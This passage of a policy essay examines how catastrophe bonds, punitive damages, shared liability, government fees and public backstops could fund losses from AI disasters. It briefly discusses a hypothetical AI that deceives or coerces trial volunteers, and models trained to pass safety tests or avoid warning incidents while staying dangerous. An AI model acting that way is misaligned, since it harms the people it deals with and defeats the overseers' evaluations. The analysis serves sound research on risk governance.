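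An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about whose model was at fault. But it also means developer A's bond would pay if developer B's model had caused the blackout, so investors would price the bond on the safety of the whole industry. The total for insured losses could also depend on a small judgment, as it did with the Kansas storm. And if insurers exclude AI from their policies, many losses will be uninsured and will not count toward that total.

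Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would move the money into escrow, and a court would later have to find the developer liable. This would stop the bond from expiring before the case ended, but people without power would still wait years for compensation.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In July 2017 the World Bank arranged pandemic insurance for the world's poorest countries by selling $320 million of catastrophe bonds and buying another $105 million of cover from insurers. Donor countries paid the premiums. The riskier bonds paid investors 11.5% a year for taking the risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

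The trigger was a set of measurements, which should have made it fast. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions among others:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- at least 250 people had died in the developing countries that the World Bank serves
- at least 20 people had died in each of two or more countries
- the number of cases in those developing countries was growing exponentially

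Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* gives 31 December 2019 as the official start of the COVID-19 outbreak. By 22 March 2020 the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases, but the bond's 12-week waiting period had two days left. In early April the outbreak failed the bond's growth test. It passed on the next calculation, which used data up to 13 April, and on 16 April the firm that checked the bond's conditions reported that the outbreak had met them all.

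The World Bank's pandemic bonds and insurance paid out $195.84 million for Covid-19, less than half of the $425 million total, because one class of bonds and insurance committed only a sixth of its money to coronaviruses. The Bank divided the payout among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The countries had to wait until mid-May for the money, while investors had received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

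Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told the Gulf Times that even a full payout would be "too expensive, too slow and too small". The World Bank pointed out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the bonds were triggered, 0.62% of the world's total. By that measure the money came early, but poor countries were doing little testing, so the count may have missed many cases.

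The bonds had already failed to pay for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo that killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died in a second country. The World Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blames the complicated trigger and argues that bonds for earthquakes in Mexico and Peru have worked better. Simple triggers can allow quick payment. After Hurricane Matthew in 2016, a Caribbean insurance facility that uses catastrophe bonds paid Haiti about $20 million within 14 days.

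Each extra condition protects investors from paying for a false alarm, but also makes the bond less likely to pay out after a real disaster. If a disaster has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions in time, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five. An AI trigger would need conditions for the size of the harm and AI's role in it, and perhaps for whose model was responsible. Nobody routinely counts the losses that AI causes, whereas public health agencies were already counting coronavirus cases.

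### What investors charge for cyber disasters

Catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks and computer failures are the closest market to the one Reti and Weil propose. The insurer Beazley sold the largest so far in December 2025, for $300 million. The bond protects Beazley against huge claims from a single event and has three layers, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in a trade publication's bond directory. The coupons in the table leave out interest on the investors' money.

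| Beazley's loss from one event | Size of layer | Expected loss per year | Coupon | Coupon ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500m to $600m | $60m | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| $600m to $1bn | $100m | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| $1bn to $1.4bn | $140m | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

Beazley therefore pays about $25 million a year for cover that should pay out an average of $3.7 million a year. The first layer has almost the same expected loss as Reti and Weil's AI bond, and its 10.5% coupon falls within their range of 10% to 14%.

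But AI is a newer risk than cyberattacks, and investors in Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds demanded 10.5 to 11.3 times the expected loss. At 11 times, an AI bond with a 2% expected loss would need a 22% coupon, and $50 million a year would support only about $227 million of bonds. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that the rating agency AM Best attributes some of the fall in prices to insurers' openness about their customers and risk models. An AI developer that kept such information secret could expect to pay more.

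Beazley also has a large number of cyber policies with claims that investors can study, which no single developer can offer. Even so, the market for tradable cyber catastrophe bonds had reached only $1.235 billion by the end of 2025. Reti and Weil's $500 million would equal about 40% of that.

The market for cyber catastrophe bonds was quiet for most of 2026. By September the only new deal was the renewal of a bond that pays for cloud outages, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). An executive at CyberCube, which models cyber risk, said investors wanted more bonds but insurers could buy cheap cover elsewhere. Developers have no cheap alternative for catastrophic AI risks. On 23 November Beazley returned to seek at least $200 million more, Evans reported in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

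The Geneva Association (2026) found that investors in cyber bonds typically want to bear only rare and extreme losses from a single event. According to Willard's *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (2026), Microsoft's outage in November 2026 cost cyber insurers an estimated $100 million to $1 billion, well below the level at which the bonds would pay. The investment manager Man Group argues in Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026) that these high thresholds should also shield investors when AI models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos become widely available. That may well be right, but the same thresholds mean most of the bonds would pay nothing for a long run of medium-sized AI attacks. A $150 million bond from the insurer Chubb is an exception because it adds up losses over a year.

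### Making the coupon depend on safety

A bond with a fixed coupon can make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer's $100 million bond has a 2% chance each year of paying out in full, and better containment would halve that chance. If the developer had to pay the $100 million itself, containment would save it $1 million a year on average. With the bond, investors bear that loss and the developer pays the same coupon either way, so containment saves it nothing until it sells its next bond. If investors lose confidence and sell, the bond's price will fall, but that doesn't cost the developer anything before then.

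Reti and Weil would therefore add a surcharge that rises and falls with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety. If the coupon followed their formula exactly, halving the risk would cut the coupon from 12% to 6%, and A would save $6 million a year. A would have a stronger incentive to reduce risk than if it bore the $100 million loss itself, because investors charge much more than their expected loss.

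Judging by Beazley's prices, the saving would be smaller. From its riskiest layer to its safest, the expected loss falls by 1.23 percentage points and the coupon by 3.5, so the coupon falls about 2.8 points for each point of expected loss. At that rate, halving A's risk would save A about $2.8 million a year. In the blackout example, where the disaster costs $6 billion, halving a 2% risk is worth $60 million a year to society. A would receive between 5% and 10% of that through the floating coupon.

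The index would have to measure how likely a developer is to cause a payout. That depends on what its models can do, how well it contains them and guards their weights, and whether its managers act on bad test results. Reti and Weil point out that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute have already developed tests for dangerous capabilities and for whether models behave as intended. But somebody would still have to turn the results into a coupon, and there is no record of disasters to show whether a developer that scores 80 out of 100 is twice as safe as one that scores 60 or only slightly safer.

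Developers would also have a reason to game the score. They could train models to do well on the index's tests without making them safer in use, or submit one model for testing while running a more dangerous one internally. They could also put off a risky project until the assessors had left. Surprise inspections and access to internal models would make this harder.

A developer that could choose its assessor might pick a lenient one. Something similar happened with hurricane bonds after the modelling firm RMS sharply raised its estimates of US hurricane losses in 2011. NAIC reports that sponsors of new bonds for American wind damage then rarely chose RMS. Reti and Weil compare their index to credit ratings, but Weil later cited the rating agencies to show why developers should not choose and pay their own auditors. A neutral body could assign the assessors instead.

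If investors distrusted the index scores, they could protect themselves by charging every developer a higher base coupon instead of getting the index fixed, and developers would then have little reason to improve.

Unlike an insurance premium, an honestly compiled index could reflect harm above the amount of cover. A regulator could give extra weight in the index to precautions against much larger disasters, which may be how the bonds could reduce the extinction-level risks that Reti and Weil mention. Because this would hardly change the investors' own risk, the extra surcharge should go to something like a victims' fund rather than to them.

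### When the disaster also hits the stock market

Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. But a blackout caused by AI that cost bondholders their investment might also cause a crash in technology shares, which many of them own.

Reti and Weil acknowledge this and answer that investors could hedge by collecting the coupon on AI bonds while betting against technology shares. For example, a fund with $100 million of AI bonds and a 12% coupon might spend $4 million a year on options that pay $50 million if technology shares crash. The fund would keep $8 million in a good year and lose about $50 million in a disaster instead of $100 million.

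Hedging the bonds with put options on technology shares could attract hedge funds, but it has drawbacks. If most buyers needed the hedge, they would demand a higher coupon to cover its cost. Technology shares might not fall in a disaster that triggers the bond, since investors could decide that one developer's accident was good for its rivals. The option sellers might also be unable to pay during a crash, so the fund's investors would face the kind of default risk that the money in the bond's account removes for victims. The hedge also only moves the loss to the option sellers, who may own technology shares too.

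Reti and Weil argue that a failed sale would also be useful, because it would suggest that the risk of an AI catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse a fairly safe bond because its trigger was vague or because they already owned too many technology shares. A regulator would have to ask investors why they refused before drawing conclusions about the developer.

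## Losses larger than any private fund

No insurer, investor or developer has enough money to pay for an AI disaster costing several trillion dollars. Scholars and policy analysts have proposed punishing near misses, making rival developers share the cost, charging developers in advance, and having the government back private insurers.

### What makes a loss uninsurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. They include whether losses happen at random, how large and frequent they are, and whether customers know much more about the risk than the insurer does. The Geneva Association applied nine of the criteria to generative AI in 2025. According to CSIS, generative AI passed only one and failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for what insurers can know.

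Correlated losses are one of the four main obstacles to insuring against a frontier AI disaster, since a single flaw can harm thousands of policyholders at once. A government copes with such losses better than an insurer because it can borrow after the disaster and repay the debt over decades.

Insurers also lack data on catastrophic harm from AI, and they can learn little about the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from claims over chatbots. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 after its chatbot misled a passenger, and a solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI-written search summaries. Insurers may learn to price such errors as claims accumulate. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect this, and think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated.

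The loss may also be too large for insurers' capital. American property and liability insurers hold roughly $1 trillion in capital, but they also need it for storms, fires and car crashes. An industry report described in the Insurance Business article *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* includes a hypothetical AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses.

Finally, a disaster could leave no working court or insurer. More capital would not help in that case, so only payments that developers make or expect to make before the disaster can influence their behavior.

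### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss, usually to punish the defendant. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed using them to charge developers for disasters that could have happened but did not.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. A system that would do this might have done something far worse, and its developer could not have ruled that out before releasing it.

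Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

- *N* is the expected harm, at the time of release, from disasters too large to compensate.
- *C<sub>P</sub>* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total harm from the system that courts can compensate.
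- *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if halving the injuries would halve the risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce the risk by only 10%.
- *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Suppose the release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster, so *N* is $2 billion. Volunteers who were deceived lost $50 million because of the system, and other patients lost $50 million because it recommended wrong doses. The table shows the award to a plaintiff who lost $1 million.

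| Plaintiff | *E<sub>P</sub>* | Calculation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived volunteer | 1 | $2bn × 1/100 × 1/0.6 | $33.3m |
| Patient given a wrong dose | 0.2 | $2bn × 1/100 × 0.2/0.6 | $6.7m |

The awards total $2 billion. Making the smaller accidents rarer would not reduce the total unless it prevented them altogether, but halving the chance of the disaster would save the developer $1 billion.

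Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the scheme would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce warning incidents. Suppose only one in five such systems would cause a lawsuit before a disaster. The developer would then expect to pay $400 million instead of $2 billion. A court could correct for this by using the harm expected before release, $20 million, as *C<sub>T</sub>*, but the awards would then total $10 billion and be harder to collect. Weil suggests that courts could instead count the harm the system had actually done, which would leave the shortfall uncorrected.

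A developer might also train a model to avoid the incidents that would warn of a disaster, without removing the danger. To address this, Weil proposes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* to give heavy weight to *E<sub>P</sub>*, so that most of the money is awarded for injuries whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely. This weighting helps a court divide the award among plaintiffs, but it has no effect if no one sues.

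American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil wants them to be available without either. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says courts are unlikely to make such a large change, though state legislatures could.

The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's loss would be constitutional. A strict limit of nine times that loss would cut the volunteer's award from $33.3 million to $9 million and the total from $2 billion to $783 million. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers might ease the constitutional problem.

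Trout objects that juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might get more from good lawyers than from safety work. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay.

Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability in general can discourage developers from looking for dangers. Under Weil's scheme, a test that found a 1 in 1,000 risk would help plaintiffs win $2 billion. Weil would also count risks that the developer should have known about, but a court may struggle to work out what a test nobody ran would have found.

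Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the strict liability that Weil favours, partly because under negligence a developer can avoid liability by taking due care, even if a disaster would bankrupt it. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and chooses between three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

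| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for the developer under strict liability | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if courts treated that as due care, because complying costs $50 million, less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer would be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence therefore improves on strict liability only if courts require less care than is best for society. Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or independent experts need to check developers' safety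 work in advance.

### Making rivals share the bill

When an American insurer fails, state guaranty funds collect money from the surviving insurers to pay its customers' claims. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. If one developer could not fully pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier developers paying more. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) had already proposed guarantee schemes for AI, mainly because courts struggle to assign liability for harm that nobody could foresee.

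Suppose a developer with $30 billion causes a $200 billion disaster, leaving $170 billion unpaid. A rival required to cover 40% of the shortfall would owe $68 billion, and one required to cover 10% would owe $17 billion. If the annual chance of this disaster is 0.1%, halving it would reduce the first rival's expected costs by $34 million a year and the second's by $8.5 million. The first rival would therefore be willing to pay for a $10 million team of inspectors that could halve the risk, but the second would prefer to let the first pay.

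The developer that caused the disaster would lose $30 billion with or without the scheme, so any extra pressure on it has to come from its rivals. Friedman suggests developers could agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. They could also share tools for detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour by models. This may be the most promising part of the proposal, because a developer that gave away such a tool would benefit whenever a rival's model became safer.

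Rivals would find it harder to restrain a developer that refused to cooperate, because they could not enter its laboratory or stop its training runs unless the law gave them that power. They might also expect to win its customers if it failed. Friedman gives no evidence that guaranty funds have led insurers to watch one another, and state regulators do much of the monitoring of insurers.

The shares would also need to reflect how careful each developer is. Friedman suggests basing them on computing power, model size and AI revenue, but under that formula a developer that improved its containment would still owe the same share.

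Moral hazard depends on when the rivals start paying. Friedman's simplest rule makes the responsible developer use up its own money first, but he would consider exceptions, such as to save a developer close to a major safety breakthrough. If rivals paid everything above $20 billion, a developer with $131 billion would have only $20 billion at stake. Friedman suggests making it repay the rest over time, which would restore some of its incentive to avoid losses if it stayed in business.

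If developers had to share the cost of a disaster, they could all fail together. The net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plus Anthropic's cash and OpenAI's announced investment, total about $1.1 trillion. That would cover at most 55% of a $2 trillion disaster and 7% of a $16 trillion one, even if the crisis didn't reduce it. If paying its share bankrupted one developer, the others would have to pay more. A limit on each share, like the one for nuclear reactor owners, could stop the failures from spreading, but victims would receive less.

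### A government fee priced by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for disasters that private insurers will not cover. Developers would pay a fee, before any disaster happens, for each training run above a certain size. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to help victims of a major disaster, so they already bear much of the risk but receive nothing for it.

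If a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, a fair fee is $200 million. A developer with $1 billion would have to pay the same fee as one with $131 billion, so being judgment-proof would not reduce what a developer pays.

The government would estimate the cost of each disaster and ask experts, including the developers, how likely it is. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

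For example, the government might ask 100 experts whether the risk is above 1 in 1,000, and what share of the other experts will say yes. Suppose they predict 20% on average, but 40% say yes. The main part of the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 40% | ln(40/20) = +0.69 |
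| No | 80% | 60% | ln(60/80) = −0.29 |

The experts who said yes earn more, although they are in the minority. The rule works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suspect that others have seen them too, and so expect "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts. Answering honestly offers the best chance of a high score, as long as most others do the same. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

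The rule rewards honest opinions, but not correct ones. If all 100 experts believe the same mistaken theory, their scores will not reveal it.

Developers also have a reason to understate the risk, since a higher estimate raises their fees. Trout would ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee and make sure that most of the experts were independent. A developer could still exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees, or collude with them to understate it. Trout recommends heavy fines for collusion and rewards for people who report it.

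The fee may also do more to limit the size of models than to encourage care. Trout criticises an old federal fee for nuclear indemnity because it depended only on a reactor's power output, but his own sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Two developers that used the same amount could pay the same fee even if only one guarded its model well. To reward the careful developer, the survey would need questions about particular precautions, and the experts would need to know which developers had taken them.

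Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the project receives (√4)² = $4 million, none of it from the government.

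The formula suits research that every developer can use, but a small group could exploit it. Suppose two developers each plan to give $4 million to a favourite project. If each developer instead splits that money equally between the two projects, each project receives $8 million, half of it public money. Trout acknowledges that the formula needs defences against such deals and that both mechanisms need more testing.

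Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI because a system's dangers are easier to judge after it has failed in a way that reveals them. Trout's fee has the advantage that it can be charged without waiting for such a failure. A government could combine the two approaches by charging a fee before training and deducting it from any punitive damages for the same risk.

### A public backstop above private cover

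After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Building projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the act, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, which businesses may decline, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

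Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its annual premiums for the relevant types of policy. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $3 billion in losses would pay $1.4 billion, and the Treasury would pay $1.6 billion.

The Treasury charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on business policies in general. A landlord who installs better barriers therefore saves nothing on the Treasury's share of the risk. A 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers warns that the programme works as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard, according to CSIS. An AI backstop could make the problem worse, because a developer decides how carefully to test and contain its models, whereas a landlord has little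 influence over whether terrorists attack.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, therefore prefers the nuclear model. He cites a design in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from an AI catastrophe, and an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses above that. He wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but collect data on AI incidents before deciding how large it should be.

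Allen also wants the law to define which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and who decides. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over whether the NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war. They settled the dispute, over about $1.4 billion, in 2024, more than six years after the attack.

Allen argues that if private insurers turn out to be able to cover AI losses, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a free guarantee can do harm before anyone uses it. Suppose a developer with $131 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster, and a precaution would halve that chance, which is worth $100 million a year to society. If the disaster happens under the backstop, an insurer pays $500 million, five developers pay $6 billion each, and the government pays the other $169.5 billion. The table assumes that the insurer and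 the government can see the precaution and adjust their prices.

| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer per year |
|---|---|
| No insurance or backstop | $65.5m |
| Free backstop, and the developer owes nothing more | About $3m |
| Free backstop, but the government recovers what it can from the developer | About $66m |
| Backstop with a fee equal to the government's expected cost, and the developer owes nothing more | $88m |

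The developer would skip a $20 million precaution only under the free backstop that released it from further liability. The two safer designs would pay victims just as much. Allen wants developers to keep a financial stake but does not propose a fee for the government's layer.

A temporary backstop can also be hard to remove. Congress has renewed the terrorism programme four times, with reforms that increased the private sector's role, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026). In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it from the end of 2027 to 2034. When the programme briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically and cover became effectively unavailable, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026). Many insurers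 now have similar exclusions ready for AI, so businesses might likewise press Congress to keep renewing an AI backstop.

### What a payment can do about extinction

No payment after human extinction could compensate anyone or punish the developer. Trout points out that governments would also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages. If the prospect of losing their lives and their money did not make the developer's owners careful enough, the threat of a lawsuit would not make them more careful.

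A fee charged before any disaster could still change a developer's decision. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all has an expected cost of $80 billion. Weil imagines a developer that accepts this risk for a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the developer on average, which is less than its expected cost to the world. An $80 billion fee would make the gamble a losing one for the developer, even if its managers did not believe in the danger.

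The fee depends almost entirely on the estimated risk. If the risk is 1 in a billion, the fee is only $80 million and the developer should go ahead, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the fee is $80 trillion, about 600 times Anthropic's cash. Experts' estimates differ by at least that much, and a near miss might not show who was right. Weil acknowledges that, short of a ban, policy cannot stop a developer from releasing a fatal system that all the available evidence suggested was safe.

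A regulator who believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 would have no reason to calculate a fee that nobody could pay, because it would be simpler to forbid the training run.
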